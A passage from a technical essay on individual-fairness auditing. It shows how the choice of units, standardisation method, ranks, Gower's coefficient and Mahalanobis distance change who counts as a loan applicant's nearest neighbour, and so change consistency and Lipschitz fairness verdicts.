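Dominance is therefore the only part of the similarity ordering that holds under every choice of units. An auditor with no exchange rate can say that Quinn is more like Ana than Rosa is, but can't rank Paul against either Quinn or Rosa.

The share of unranked pairs rises quickly as predictors are added. If a separate coin toss decided which of two candidates is closer on each predictor, dominance would rank half of all pairs with two predictors, one in eight with four, and one in 512 with ten. Real predictors are often correlated, which makes dominance more common than this. For example, someone with an income close to Ana's is more likely to have savings close to hers. But once each candidate is closer on at least one predictor, adding more predictors can't make either candidate dominate.

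Database researchers use the same relation to search for good options when they don't know what the user cares about. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *Eclipse*, give the example of four hotels for a conference:

| Hotel | Distance from venue | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 mile | $600 |
| 2 | 4 miles | $400 |
| 3 | 6 miles | $100 |
| 4 | 8 miles | $500 |

Hotel 4 is farther away and more expensive than hotels 2 and 3, so they dominate it. The other three hotels make up what database researchers call the skyline, the options that no other option dominates. An auditor could compute a skyline around Ana to find everyone who might be her nearest neighbour. Liu and colleagues warn that the skyline can be very large, and in the worst case includes the whole dataset.

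A candidate can be on the skyline and still not be nearest under any choice of units. If the score is a weighted sum of distance and price, hotel 2 can beat hotel 1 at some weights and hotel 3 at others, but never both at once. If the score adds squares, as Euclidean distance does, hotel 2 is nearest when a mile counts for $100, with a score of 32 against 37 for each of the other two. The list of possible nearest neighbours therefore depends on the formula as well as the records.

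Liu and colleagues also let the user give a range for the ratio of the weights, rather than one exact rate or none at all. One option then counts as better than another if it does at least as well throughout the range. They prove that, with two attributes, checking the two ends is enough. The same holds for Ana, because the gap between the two squared distances rises or falls steadily with e². If everyone involved agrees that a year counts for between $500 and $2,000, Quinn is nearer than Paul at both ends and therefore throughout the range. If some of them would go up to $5,000, the range does not settle who is nearer.

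### Four kinds of change

Adding a constant to a predictor does not change who is nearest. If an auditor replaced age with years since turning 18, the three ages would become 12, 14 and 21, with the same gaps as before. Recording the year of birth instead has no effect either, since it only reverses the sign of each gap.

Multiplying every predictor by the same number changes all the distances but leaves everyone's neighbours the same. In practice, changes of unit are rarely this uniform. When a bank converts its table from dollars to yen, it multiplies income, savings and debts by the same number, so their weights relative to one another stay the same, but it leaves age unchanged. With income in thousands of dollars, a one-year difference in age counts as much as a $1,000 difference in income. With income in thousands of yen, at 150 yen to the dollar, it counts only as much as a difference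 of about $7.

Multiplying one predictor by itself changes its exchange rate with all the others, so neighbours may change wherever neither candidate dominates.

A nonlinear change, such as replacing income with its logarithm, alters the gaps within a predictor. Equal ratios then give equal gaps, so the difference between $20,000 and $40,000 counts as much as the difference between $50,000 and $100,000. This may suit a task in which an extra $1,000 matters more to a poor applicant than to a rich one. It also removes the dependence on currency, because multiplying income by a number only adds a constant to its logarithm. However, the nearest neighbour still depends on the exchange rate between income and age. Paul earns 40% more than Ana and Quinn earns 4% more, and Paul becomes nearer once a year of age counts for more than about a 3.9% difference in income. Switching from natural logarithms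 to base 10 is also a change of unit, because it multiplies the predictor by 0.43.

Taking logarithms can even reverse dominance. Suppose Ana earns $50,000 and two candidates of her age earn $25,000 and $80,000. The first candidate's income differs from hers by $25,000 and the second's by $30,000, so the first dominates whatever the currency. But the first earns half as much as Ana and the second only 1.6 times as much, so the second is closer on a logarithmic scale. This can't happen when both candidates earn more than Ana or both earn less, because a logarithm keeps incomes in the same order.

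Applicants with no income cause a further problem, since zero has no logarithm. A common workaround is to add 1 to every income before taking logarithms. The choice of unit then matters again, because the 1 may be a dollar or a thousand dollars. The gap between Ana and an applicant with no income is 10.8 if incomes are recorded in dollars, but 3.9 if they are recorded in thousands.

### Which statements about distance are meaningful

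Psychologists met a general form of this problem when they tried to measure sensations such as loudness. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether anyone could do it, and couldn't agree. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, responded by sorting scales according to how far people can change the numbers without spoiling the scale. The loan examples in this table are additions to his scheme:

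| Type of scale | Example from a loan table | Permissible changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | code for occupation | any relabelling that keeps different classes apart |
| Ordinal | job grade | any change that keeps the order |
| Interval | date of application | multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant |
| Ratio | income | multiplying by a positive number |

Stevens held that a statistic is appropriate for a scale only if it is invariant under the permissible changes of that scale. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains the reasoning with lengths. Inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so a conclusion shouldn't depend on which one someone used. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky later developed an axiomatic theory of measurement in the three-volume *Foundations of Measurement*, whose first volume appeared in 1971. In this tradition, a numerical statement is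 meaningful if no permissible change of scale can turn it from true to false.

Luce and Suppes classify age as a ratio scale in *Representational Measurement Theory*. Its zero point, birth, isn't arbitrary, but nothing in the procedure for measuring age makes the year a better unit than the month. Income is also a ratio scale. Because anyone may change the unit of income without changing the unit of age, "Quinn is nearer to Ana than Paul is" and "Ana's consistency is 1" both fail the test. "Quinn is closer to Ana in income" passes, as does any statement that one candidate dominates another. The statement that Paul becomes nearer once a year of age counts for more than $2,268 of income also passes, because its units are specified. If age is measured in months, the threshold is $189 per month.

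Ordinal predictors are worse because recoding them can change who is closer even on a single column. Suppose a bank codes job grades from 1 to 4, Ana has grade 2, and two candidates have grades 1 and 4. The candidate with grade 1 is closer to Ana. If the bank recodes the four grades as 1, 5, 6 and 7, keeping their order, the candidate with the top grade is now closer. An auditor can safely say who is closer on such a column only if both candidates' grades are above Ana's, both are below, or one of them matches hers.

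One could object that this test is too strict, and Stevens partly agreed. He wrote that researchers often break the strict rules by calculating means and standard deviations from ordinal data, and that banning this would probably do no good because the results are often fruitful, though he advised caution in drawing conclusions from them. Similarly, an auditor could use an arbitrary scale to find cases worth a second look. The objection is weaker when the auditor reports a score as a finding about the bank, since the score may reflect the choice of units.

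The invariance test can also be too lenient. Luce and Suppes call counting an absolute scale because it leaves no unit to choose. If a table held only counts, such as the number of children and the number of missed payments, every statement about Euclidean distance would pass. But the distance would still give a difference of one child the same weight as a difference of one missed payment. Passing the test shows that a comparison doesn't depend on an arbitrary unit, but it doesn't show that this weighting makes sense for loans.

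### Rescaling one predictor under the Lipschitz condition

The Lipschitz condition also depends on the scale of each predictor, even though it doesn't use neighbours. Suppose income is in hundreds of thousands of dollars and age is in decades. Ana and Paul differ by 0.2 on each, so they are about 0.28 apart. The bank's rule is deterministic and gives them different decisions, so the total variation distance between their treatments is 1. This is greater than 0.28, so the pair violates the condition. Paul and Quinn, who are 0.72 apart, violate it too. If income is in tens of thousands instead, the two distances are about 2.0 and 1.9, and neither pair violates the condition.

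Here, multiplying a predictor by more than 1 can only increase distances, so it can turn violations into compliance but never the reverse. In a nearest-neighbour audit, the same rescaling can raise or lower the consistency score. If the bank had approved Quinn and refused Paul, changing the unit from thousands to tens of thousands would have raised Ana's own score from 0 to 1 instead of lowering it.

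Rescaling one predictor doesn't change the distance between two people who match on it. If Sam also earns $50,000, is 32 and got a loan, he and Ana are 0.2 apart and violate the condition whatever unit income is measured in. Multiplying the whole metric by a large enough number would make this pair satisfy the condition too.

A small enough unit can nevertheless make the condition trivial to satisfy. In *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, Räz (2022) considers a metric that puts any two different people at distance 1, in a dataset detailed enough to tell everyone apart. If differences in treatment can't exceed 1, every possible decision rule then satisfies the condition. At the other extreme, if all distances are zero, only a rule that treats everyone identically satisfies it. Räz concludes that how restrictive the condition is depends on how much weight the metric puts on the features that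 distinguish individuals.

If income is recorded in whole dollars and no two applicants have the same recorded income, every pair is at least 1 apart, so the bank can approve or refuse anyone without violating the condition. Shrinking the income scale towards zero makes the condition stricter, because applicants of the same age must then receive almost the same treatment however much their incomes differ. The bank can still treat applicants of different ages differently.

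## What standardisation settles and what it leaves open

Standardisation removes a predictor's unit by dividing its values by a measure of their spread, such as the standard deviation or range, so an auditor doesn't have to choose between dollars and thousands of dollars. If a bank switches from dollars to cents, every income gap becomes 100 times larger, but so does the standard deviation of income, so their ratio stays the same. The distance still weighs income gaps against age gaps, and the spread of the two columns now determines that weighting.

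### Dividing by the spread

Three common methods subtract something from each value and divide by a measure of spread:

| Method | Rescaled value |
|---|---|
| z-score | (x − mean) / standard deviation |
| Min-max scaling | (x − minimum) / (maximum − minimum) |
| Robust scaling | (x − median) / interquartile range |

The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared difference from the mean. The interquartile range is the gap between the value that a quarter of people fall below and the value that three quarters fall below. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the gap between two people, so only the divisors affect it. The income divisor divided by the age divisor gives the number of dollars that count as much as one year of age.

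Suppose Ana ($50,000, aged 30), Paul ($70,000, 32) and Quinn ($52,000, 39) are now among 1,000 applicants with an average income of $50,000. All three rows below describe the same 1,000 people:

| Method | Income divisor | Age divisor | A year counts for | Ana to Paul | Ana to Quinn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-score | $20,000 | 12 years | $1,667 | 1.01 | 0.76 |
| Min-max | $500,000 | 60 years | $8,333 | 0.052 | 0.150 |
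| Robust | $18,000 | 18 years | $1,000 | 1.12 | 0.51 |

Quinn is nearer under z-scores and robust scaling. Paul is nearer under min-max scaling, because it is the only one of the three methods that treats a year as worth more than $2,268, the point at which the nearer person switches. All three methods cancel changes of unit and added constants, but not nonlinear changes such as taking logarithms. Even so, their exchange rates between years and dollars differ by a factor of eight.

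The income range is so wide because one applicant earns $510,000. If that person withdraws and the next highest income is $130,000, the range falls from $500,000 to $120,000. A year then counts as much as $2,000 of income, and Quinn is nearer again, at a distance of 0.151 against 0.170. Van de Velden, Iodice D'Enza and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased mixed variables distance*, warn that range scaling is very sensitive to outliers. The z-score is less sensitive, but the same applicant still accounts for more than half the variance of income, and without them the standard deviation drops to about $13,700.

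The interquartile range would hardly move, but it can fail on other columns. If more than three quarters of applicants have never missed a payment, the interquartile range of missed payments is zero, and the auditor can't divide by it.

### Who else applied

Suppose the same three people apply to a bank with richer customers, where the standard deviation of income is $50,000 and that of age is still 12 years. A year of age now counts as much as $4,167 of income. Under z-scores, Paul is 0.43 from Ana and Quinn is 0.75 from her, so Paul is now nearer. The other customers affect this order only through the standard deviation, so they don't have to resemble Ana. If the standard deviation of age stays at 12 years, the order switches once that of income passes about $27,200. At the first bank, adding one applicant of average age with an income of $650,000 would be enough to switch it.

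Standard deviations, ranges and correlations have to be computed from a reference population, and somebody has to choose it. It could be this month's applicants, everyone who has ever applied, or all adults in the country. *A General Coefficient of Similarity and Some of Its Properties* (Gower, 1971) allows the range to come from either the whole population or the sample. Turcotte recommends computing the scale from the training data only. In the house-price example, the training data are two houses, and one room counts as much as 55 square feet. Including the house awaiting a price would lower this to 53, close to the point (just under 50) at which the nearest neighbour changes.

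Adjusting the predictors before computing distances can also change the reference population, though less obviously. *B-Fair* removes the part of each predictor that depends on location, then sets the scale from the variation left over. Suppose incomes vary by $20,000 across a city but by only $8,000 once location is accounted for, while ages vary by 12 years in both cases. A one-year difference in age then counts as much as a $667 difference in income, down from $1,667 before the adjustment.

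Even collecting more records from an unchanged population can change how much a difference on one predictor counts relative to a difference on another. In simulations by van de Velden and colleagues, the average range-scaled difference between two people on a bell-shaped predictor fell from 0.25 to 0.19 as the sample grew from 50 to 500, presumably because larger samples contain more extreme values. On a predictor spread evenly between fixed limits, it fell only from 0.35 to 0.33.

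One could argue that similarity should depend on the pool when applicants compete for a fixed number of university places. How they compare with each other may be what matters, and a gap that looks large in one year's applications may be ordinary in the next. I think this argument is much weaker for loans, because Ana's ability to repay doesn't depend on who else applied that month.

### What z-scores make equal

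The usual argument for z-scores is that they stop one predictor from dominating the distance. What they equalise is the average squared gap. Let X and Y be the incomes of two people drawn independently at random from a population with mean μ and variance σ². Then

(X − Y)² = (X − μ)² + (Y − μ)² − 2(X − μ)(Y − μ).

The first two terms each average σ², by the definition of variance, and the last averages zero because the two draws are independent. The average squared difference between two random people is therefore 2σ².

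With income in thousands of dollars, the variances in the first table are 400 for income and 144 for age, so income accounts for 74% of the average squared distance. With income in dollars, it accounts for more than 99.9999%. After z-scoring, every variance is 1, so every predictor contributes exactly 2 to the average squared distance.

*Cluster analysis in the book "The elements of statistical learning"* (Liao, 2019) reproduces a passage in which Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman derive this result and then warn against relying on it. They write that giving every predictor equal influence "can be highly counterproductive", because some differences reflect more real dissimilarity than others. In their simulated example, standardisation blurs together two clearly separate groups. A predictor that separates two groups well has a large variance because of that separation, so dividing by the standard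 deviation shrinks the difference that matters most. They compare choosing a distance to deciding how heavily to penalise a wrong prediction, which also depends on considerations outside the data.

Their concern is finding clusters, but the point also applies to fairness. Suppose the bank's table includes the last digit of each applicant's phone number. After z-scoring, that column contributes as much to the average squared distance as income does, though nobody would say it matters as much to a loan. The auditor can delete the column, but that is a judgement about relevance. The same kind of judgement applies to age, which z-scoring also weights without regard to the task.

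The equality also holds only on average. Age supplies 98% of the squared distance between Ana and Quinn, and income supplies 97% of that between Ana and Paul. And it holds only for squared gaps. Van de Velden and colleagues simulated the average absolute gap, which Manhattan distance uses, for 500 people and several shapes of distribution:

| Distribution | z-score | Min-max | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
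| Bell-shaped (normal) | 1.13 | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| Even (uniform) | 1.15 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Skewed | 0.77 | 0.09 | 1.49 |
| Two peaks | 1.06 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Incomes are usually skewed, with a few very high values. Min-max scaling gives the skewed predictor the smallest average gap and robust scaling gives it the largest, so switching between them could change income from a minor influence into the main one. Van de Velden and colleagues propose dividing each predictor by its own average gap, which makes the contributions equal whatever the distribution. They call the result "unbiased", meaning that no predictor gains influence from its type or scale, and offer it as a more objective starting point for exploring data.

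Standardisation also affects the Lipschitz condition. Ana and Paul got opposite decisions, which the condition allows only if they are at least 1 apart. They meet this requirement under z-scores (1.01 apart) but not under min-max scaling (0.052 apart). With 20 z-scored predictors, the average squared distance is 40 and a typical pair is about 6 apart, so the condition rarely constrains anyone.

### Ranks

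An auditor can also discard the values and keep only their order. Cattaneo, Han and Lin (2025), in *On Rosenbaum's Rank-based Matching Estimator*, replace each value with the share of people whose value is no higher, and then use Euclidean distance. Transforming a predictor in a way that preserves the order of its values, such as taking logarithms, then leaves the distances unchanged, and an extreme income counts only as the highest rank.

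The exchange rate is now between shares of the reference population, so passing 1% of applicants in income counts as much as passing 1% in age. The number of dollars needed to pass 1% of applicants varies along the income scale. Suppose 4% of applicants earn more than Ana but no more than Quinn, and 35% earn more than Ana but no more than Paul. For age, the shares are 27% for Quinn and 6% for Paul. Quinn is then 0.27 from Ana, and Paul is 0.36 from her. If a large local employer paid many applicants $51,000, raising Quinn's income share to 31% and leaving the other three shares unchanged, Quinn would be 0.41 from Ana and Paul would be nearer. The $2,000 between Ana and Quinn would count for almost eight times as much because more applicants would earn an amount in between.

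Ranks look well suited to ordered categories such as job grades, whose codes are arbitrary, but the nearest neighbour can depend on how ties are ranked. Suppose 10% of applicants have grade 1, 60% have grade 2, 5% have grade 3 and 25% have grade 4. Ana has grade 2, and two candidates have grades 1 and 4. By the formula above, the candidate with grade 1 is 0.60 from Ana and the one with grade 4 is 0.30 from her. If tied people get their average rank instead, the distances become 0.35 and 0.475, so the candidate with grade 1 is closer. Hastie and colleagues describe a third convention, which spaces the grades equally however many people hold each one and also makes grade 1 closer. The theory that Cattaneo and colleagues develop assumes continuous predictors, which have no ties.

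Cattaneo and colleagues prove that ranks have good statistical properties for estimating the average effect of a treatment, when a regression model corrects for imperfect matches. Because their result concerns a population average, it does not guarantee that the person matched with Ana is like her in the ways that matter for a loan.

### Categories and rare traits

Gower's coefficient, which taxonomists used to compare organisms, combines numeric and categorical predictors by averaging one similarity score per predictor. When no values are missing, 1 minus the coefficient is the distance that Alvarez and Ruggieri use in situation testing. For a numeric predictor, the distance is the gap between two people divided by the predictor's range. For a categorical predictor, it is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. The overall distance is the average across predictors. With the ranges above, Paul's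 distance from Ana is 0.037 and Quinn's is 0.077.

Gower divided by the range because it was easier to calculate than the standard deviation, which he thought had little meaning in very mixed populations. Changing a variable's units does not affect the coefficient, but in this table a difference in occupation counts as much as a difference of $500,000 in income or 60 years in age. D'Orazio (2024), in *Gower's Similarity Coefficients with Automatic Weight Selection*, gives an example using smoking and age, with an age range of 85 years. A 15-year-old and a 78-year-old who both smoke are 0.37 apart, while two 24-year-olds, only one of whom smokes, are 0.5 apart. *Hybrid Density- and Partition-based Clustering Algorithm for Data with Mixed-type Variables* (2019) explains the imbalance by noting that a categorical variable always contributes either the smallest or the largest possible amount,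 while numeric variables mostly contribute amounts in between.

Missing answers can also reduce the distance between two people. Gower's coefficient skips a predictor if either person's value is missing and averages the rest. In the earlier example with a salary range of £80,000, Ben the driver was 0.336 from Ana the nurse, mostly because their occupations differ. If Ben leaves his occupation blank, the distance falls to 0.0035.

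Gower's distance never exceeds 1. Under the Lipschitz condition, a bank that doesn't use lotteries may therefore give two people different decisions only if they are at opposite ends of every numerical range and differ in every category.

Gower allowed for weights but wrote that a rational set was hard to find. Taxonomists were already arguing about weighting. Those who favoured numerical methods preferred to leave the scores unweighted, while traditionalists held that some characters had always been more important than others. D'Orazio chooses weights automatically, so that the distance on each predictor is about equally correlated with the overall distance. This corrects the excess influence of categorical predictors, but neither equal correlation nor equal variance measures how relevant a predictor is.

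Another approach codes a yes-or-no trait as 1 or 0 and z-scores it like any other number. If a share p of people have the trait, its variance is p(1 − p), so a mismatch adds 1/√[p(1 − p)] to the distance between two people who are otherwise identical. With the standard deviations in the first table, this comes to:

| Share with the trait | Distance added | Equivalent in income | Equivalent in age |
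|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | $40,000 | 24 years |
| 10% | 3.3 | $67,000 | 40 years |
| 1% | 10.1 | $201,000 | 121 years |

Suppose the trait is a degree from abroad, and ten of the 1,000 applicants have one. Unless their incomes are very far apart, each of the ten is closer to the other nine than to anyone else, so their five nearest neighbours all have foreign degrees. If the bank refuses all ten and approves everyone else, every applicant gets the same decision as all of their neighbours, and the consistency score is a perfect 1. Žliobaitė's lender with two segregated neighbourhoods gets the same score, but here the ten may live and earn like everyone else, and it is the scaling that separates them from the other applicants.

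Rosenbaum, in *Robust Mahalanobis Distance Matrix for Optimal Matching*, describes the same problem when researchers match patients or other subjects by US state. A mismatch on Wyoming counts for much more than a mismatch on California because fewer people live in Wyoming. To fix this, Rosenbaum converts each column to ranks, with average ranks for ties, and then treats every column as if it had the variance of ranks without ties. If the columns are uncorrelated, a mismatch on any yes-or-no trait then adds about 1.7, however rare the trait is, which is as much as passing half of all applicants in the income ranking.

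No method can make both the mismatches and the average contributions equal when some traits are rarer than others. If a share p of people have a trait, two random people differ on it with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% for an evenly split trait and about 2% for one that 1% of people have. If every mismatch counts the same, the rare trait therefore contributes about 1/25 as much on average. For the two to contribute equally, a mismatch on the rare trait has to count for far more. *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Data-Restricted Binary Classification* (2024) tries to make all predictors contribute about equally by giving numerical predictors a variance of one half and counting each categorical mismatch as 1. But a normally distributed predictor then contributes about 0.8 on average, an evenly split trait 0.5 and a 1% trait only 0.02.

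### Predictors that count twice

Replacing age with year of birth doesn't change distances, but adding year of birth alongside age does. Both columns have the same standard deviation, so after z-scoring the distance counts every age gap twice. In the first table, the distance from Ana to Paul rises from 1.01 to 1.03, and the distance to Quinn rises from 0.76 to 1.07. Paul is now nearer to Ana than Quinn is, although the new column adds no information. A year of age now counts for as much as $2,357, up from $1,667.

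Many tables contain several columns that reflect much the same thing, though few contain exact duplicates. Income, savings, home value and credit limit all tend to rise with wealth, so a distance that weights them equally gives wealth a large weight. That weight depends on how many such columns the bank happened to record. Min-max scaling, robust scaling, ranks and Gower's coefficient all have this problem because they rescale each column separately.

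### The Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis (1936), in *On the Generalised Distance in Statistics*, set out a distance that takes correlations into account. Its usual form for two people x and y is

d(x, y) = √[(x − y)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − y)].

Here x − y is the column of gaps between the two people, ᵀ turns it into a row, and S is the covariance matrix. The diagonal of S holds the variance of each predictor. The other entries hold the covariances, which are positive when two predictors tend to rise together. S⁻¹ is the inverse of S. If all the covariances are zero, the formula reduces to Euclidean distance on z-scores. With two predictors, z-scored gaps u and v, and correlation r, it becomes

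d² = (u² − 2ruv + v²) / (1 − r²).

The distance is the same after any invertible linear change of the predictors, meaning one that mixes and rescales the columns in a way that can be undone. To prove this, replace each person's record x with Ax + b, where A is an invertible matrix and b is a fixed column of numbers. The constant b cancels when one record is subtracted from another, so the new gaps are A(x − y). The new covariance matrix is ASAᵀ. The new squared distance is therefore

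(x − y)ᵀAᵀ (ASAᵀ)⁻¹ A(x − y) = (x − y)ᵀAᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹ S⁻¹ A⁻¹A(x − y) = (x − y)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − y),

which is the old one.

The Mahalanobis distance stays the same under any change of units, and under any other linear change to the predictors that loses no information. For example, a bank could record income and spending, or income and the amount left after spending. Both tables hold the same information and give the same Mahalanobis distances, but z-scores generally give different distances for them. Replacing predictors with ratios, such as debt divided by income, or with logarithms can change the Mahalanobis distance, because these changes aren't linear.

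S cannot be inverted if two columns are exact duplicates, so the auditor has to drop one of them or use a generalised inverse, which counts the pair once. When columns overlap only partly, the formula gives less weight to what they share. If two predictors have a correlation of 0.8, two people who differ by one standard deviation on both, in the same direction, are 1.41 apart under z-scores and 1.05 apart under the Mahalanobis distance.

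Van de Velden and colleagues describe an equivalent calculation. They rotate the data, which replaces the predictors with uncorrelated combinations of them called principal components, then divide each component by its standard deviation and take the Euclidean distance. A difference of one standard deviation therefore counts equally on every component. As with z-scores, each component contributes 2 to the average squared distance, whether or not it is relevant to the decision.

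### Correlation as a guide to relevance

Some components hardly vary, and dividing by their small standard deviations magnifies them. Suppose the bank records each applicant's income twice, once from a tax return and once as the applicant declared it. Both columns have a standard deviation of $20,000, and their correlation is 0.99. Vera's tax return shows the same income as Ana's, but Vera declared $2,800 more than Ana did. Will earns $20,000 more than Ana according to both columns. Vera and Will are both at a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.0 from Ana. The $2,800 discrepancy counts for as much as the $20,000 difference in income because the two are about equally unusual in this table.

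The Mahalanobis distance can also reverse dominance, placing an applicant who is closer on every predictor farther away overall, which no change of units can do. Suppose Tom is 24 and earns $60,000, and Uma is 39 and earns $62,000. Tom is closer to Ana than Uma is on both predictors. With the standard deviations in the first table, z-scores put Tom 0.71 from Ana and Uma 0.96 from her. But if income and age have a correlation of 0.6, the Mahalanobis distances are 1.12 for Tom and 0.77 for Uma. The order switches at a correlation of about 0.3. Older applicants in this pool tend to earn more, so Uma, who is older than Ana and earns more, differs from her in a common way. Tom is younger than Ana and earns more, which is unusual. The reference population affects the result through the correlations as well as the standard deviations, so Tom could be nearer to Ana at one bank and Uma at another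 even if incomes and ages are equally spread at both.

Rare traits and outliers also remain a problem. Rosenbaum warns that the ordinary Mahalanobis distance gives too much weight to rare yes-or-no traits, and that one extreme value may leave a predictor with no weight at all.

Discounting correlated predictors makes sense when they measure the same thing twice, but less sense when they are separate merits that often go together. Suppose a lender adds up applicants' z-scores for credit history and savings, which have a correlation of 0.8, and approves those with a high enough total. One applicant is a standard deviation above another, Ana, on both. A third is a standard deviation above Ana on credit history and a standard deviation below her on savings, so the lender gives them the same total and treats them as equals. Yet the Mahalanobis distance from Ana is 1.05 for the first applicant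 and 3.16 for the third.

Choosing a distance therefore requires knowledge of the task, as *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* acknowledges. The paper uses Euclidean distance for simplicity and leaves the Mahalanobis distance to future work. An auditor can also keep the Mahalanobis formula but replace its inverse covariance matrix with one learned from people's judgements of who is similar.

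## How far fairness verdicts move when neighbours change

Rescaling the predictors can give Ana a different nearest neighbour, but her consistency score changes only if the bank treated the new neighbour differently from the old one. The effect on an audit therefore depends on how many neighbours change and how the bank's decisions about the new ones compare with its decisions about the old ones. The published evidence covers small random errors in the predictors much better than it covers rescaling.

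### How much movement a neighbourhood can absorb

Maity considers a table in which everyone's predictors shift slightly, perhaps through measurement error, while the model's predictions stay the same. For Ana, a person in the table, the separation margin is the distance to the nearest person outside her k nearest neighbours minus the distance to the farthest of those neighbours. Maity proves that if nobody moves by more than ε and Ana's margin is greater than 4ε, she keeps the same k neighbours.

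Each person moves by at most ε, so the distance between any two people changes by at most 2ε. Ana's neighbours therefore end up at most 2ε farther from her, and everyone else at most 2ε nearer, so the margin shrinks by at most 4ε. If the original margin was larger than 4ε, every neighbour is still closer than every non-neighbour.

Four is the smallest multiple that works in every case. Suppose Ana is on a line between her only neighbour and a non-neighbour. If each of the three moves by ε, with the neighbour moving away from Ana while Ana and the non-neighbour move towards each other, her margin shrinks by exactly 4ε.

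With the z-scores from the table of 1,000 applicants, Ana is 0.76 from Quinn and 1.01 from Paul. If these three were the only people to compare and k were 1, Ana's margin would be about 0.26, and movements of up to 0.064 could not change her nearest neighbour. That allows for an error of about $1,290 in everyone's income, or about nine months in everyone's age. If two people tie for the last place in a neighbourhood, the margin is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing.

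### Maity's tests with random noise

When some neighbours do change, Maity limits the change in a person's average score to the number of people who leave the neighbourhood plus the number who join it, divided by k. This limit holds if each comparison with a neighbour scores between 0 and 1. When one newcomer replaces one of Ana's ten neighbours, the limit is 0.2. That is twice as large as it needs to be, because the swap changes only one of the ten terms in the average, and by at most 1, so her score can't move by more than 0.1.

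Maity tested these results on three public datasets: Adult, which contains US census records; Bank Marketing; and COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants. Maity standardised the continuous predictors, gave each category its own column of zeros and ones, and trained a logistic regression on each dataset. The audit used Euclidean distance and ten neighbours. Maity then moved everyone in a random direction by up to a fixed distance and repeated this 30 times. With movements of up to 0.05, the largest effects were:

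| Dataset | Change in a distance (limit 0.100) | Loss of margin (limit 0.200) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.033 | 0.032 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.038 | 0.047 |
| COMPAS | 0.066 | 0.025 |

Maity had proved the limits, so no result could exceed them, but it is useful to know that random noise stayed far from the worst case for the margin. This may be because, in a table with many columns, a random movement is unlikely to point along the line between two people, and a movement at right angles to that line hardly changes the distance between them.

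With movements of up to 0.20, the largest that Maity tried, many neighbourhoods changed but the scores barely did:

| Dataset | Neighbourhoods unchanged | Average number leaving or joining | Average change in a person's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 76.5% | 0.52 | 0.0024 |
| Bank Marketing | 70.5% | 0.63 | 0.0015 |
| COMPAS | 51.5% | 2.20 | 0.0043 |

COMPAS was the least stable, which Maity attributes to its smaller separation margins. Even there, the average person's score moved by less than half a percentage point, so most new neighbours must have had predictions much like those of the people they replaced. A whole dataset's average score would move even less, because some people's scores rise while others fall.

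Every trial in the experiments adds noise to the same standardised table, so the normalisation never varies. The results therefore suggest that an audit can be robust to small errors in the data, but they don't show that it is robust to a different choice of scaling.

### Rescaling moves people much farther

Switching Ana's bank from z-scores to min-max scaling raises the value of a year of age from $1,667 to $8,333. Only this exchange rate affects who is nearest, so the switch has the same effect as dividing the z-scored incomes by five and keeping the z-scored ages unchanged. Paul's income is one standard deviation above the average, so he moves by 0.8, four times the largest movement in Maity's tests. The applicant who earns $510,000 is 23 standard deviations above the average and moves by 18.4. Ana's margin would then have to be greater than 73.6 for the theorem to guarantee that her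 neighbours stay the same.

A margin that is too small for the theorem doesn't mean that neighbours will change. The theorem allows for everyone moving independently in the worst possible direction, whereas rescaling stretches or squeezes the whole table at once. A test that uses ratios suits this case better. Suppose the new scaling multiplies each predictor by some factor, of which the largest is a and the smallest is b. Every distance d then ends up between bd and ad. Ana keeps her neighbours if

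a/b < (distance to the nearest non-neighbour) / (distance to the farthest neighbour).

With only Paul and Quinn to compare, the ratio on the right is 1.34, so Quinn must remain nearest as the value of a year rises from $1,667 to $2,233. The actual switching point is only slightly higher, at $2,268.

In a large table, the ratio is usually much closer to 1. If people are evenly scattered around Ana on two predictors, there is a 50% chance that the eleventh-nearest person is less than 3.5% farther away than the tenth. With ten predictors, that figure falls to 0.7%. Even a modest rescaling can then change who is among her ten nearest neighbours.

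Simple geometry gives an idea of how many neighbours a larger rescaling would replace. Suppose again that people are evenly scattered on two predictors. Ana's neighbours fill a circle around her. After the rescaling, her new neighbours fill an ellipse of the same area on the old scales, longer in the direction of the predictor that has lost weight. If the exchange rate changes by a factor of t, where t is greater than 1, the ellipse covers this share of the circle, with the angle in radians:

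share of neighbours kept = (4/π) × arctan(1/√t).

For the scalings of income and age in the earlier examples, this gives:

| Change of scaling | Value of a year | Factor | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| z-score to robust | $1,667 to $1,000 | 1.7 | 84% |
| z-score at Ana's bank to z-score at the richer bank | $1,667 to $4,167 | 2.5 | 72% |
| z-score to min-max | $1,667 to $8,333 | 5.0 | 54% |
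| Robust to min-max | $1,000 to $8,333 | 8.3 | 42% |

Switching from z-scores to min-max scaling would replace between four and five of Ana's ten neighbours. The strongest noise in Maity's tests replaced about one in ten neighbours on COMPAS and fewer on the other datasets. Real applicants are not evenly scattered, so these shares are only a rough guide.

The effect on the score depends on the decision rule. Suppose the bank approves everyone above a certain income, whatever their age, and scores 0.95 under z-scores. Only people near the cut-off have neighbours with a different decision. Min-max scaling makes each neighbourhood √5 (about 2.24) times as long in the direction of income, so the shortfall from a perfect score grows from 0.05 to about 0.11 and the score falls to 0.89. If the bank had used a cut-off on age instead, min-max scaling would make each neighbourhood 2.24 times narrower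 in the direction of age and raise the score from 0.95 to 0.98. A simple cut-off scores better when the distance gives more weight to the predictor that the bank uses.

### More neighbours, or a wider circle

An auditor can also change the neighbourhoods without moving anyone. Zhao and Ng, in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, trained neural networks on Adult, to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and on COMPAS, to predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. They then calculated the average consistency of the same yes-or-no predictions with three values of k:

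| k | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.893 | 0.880 |
| 10 | 0.876 | 0.847 |
| 15 | 0.866 | 0.830 |

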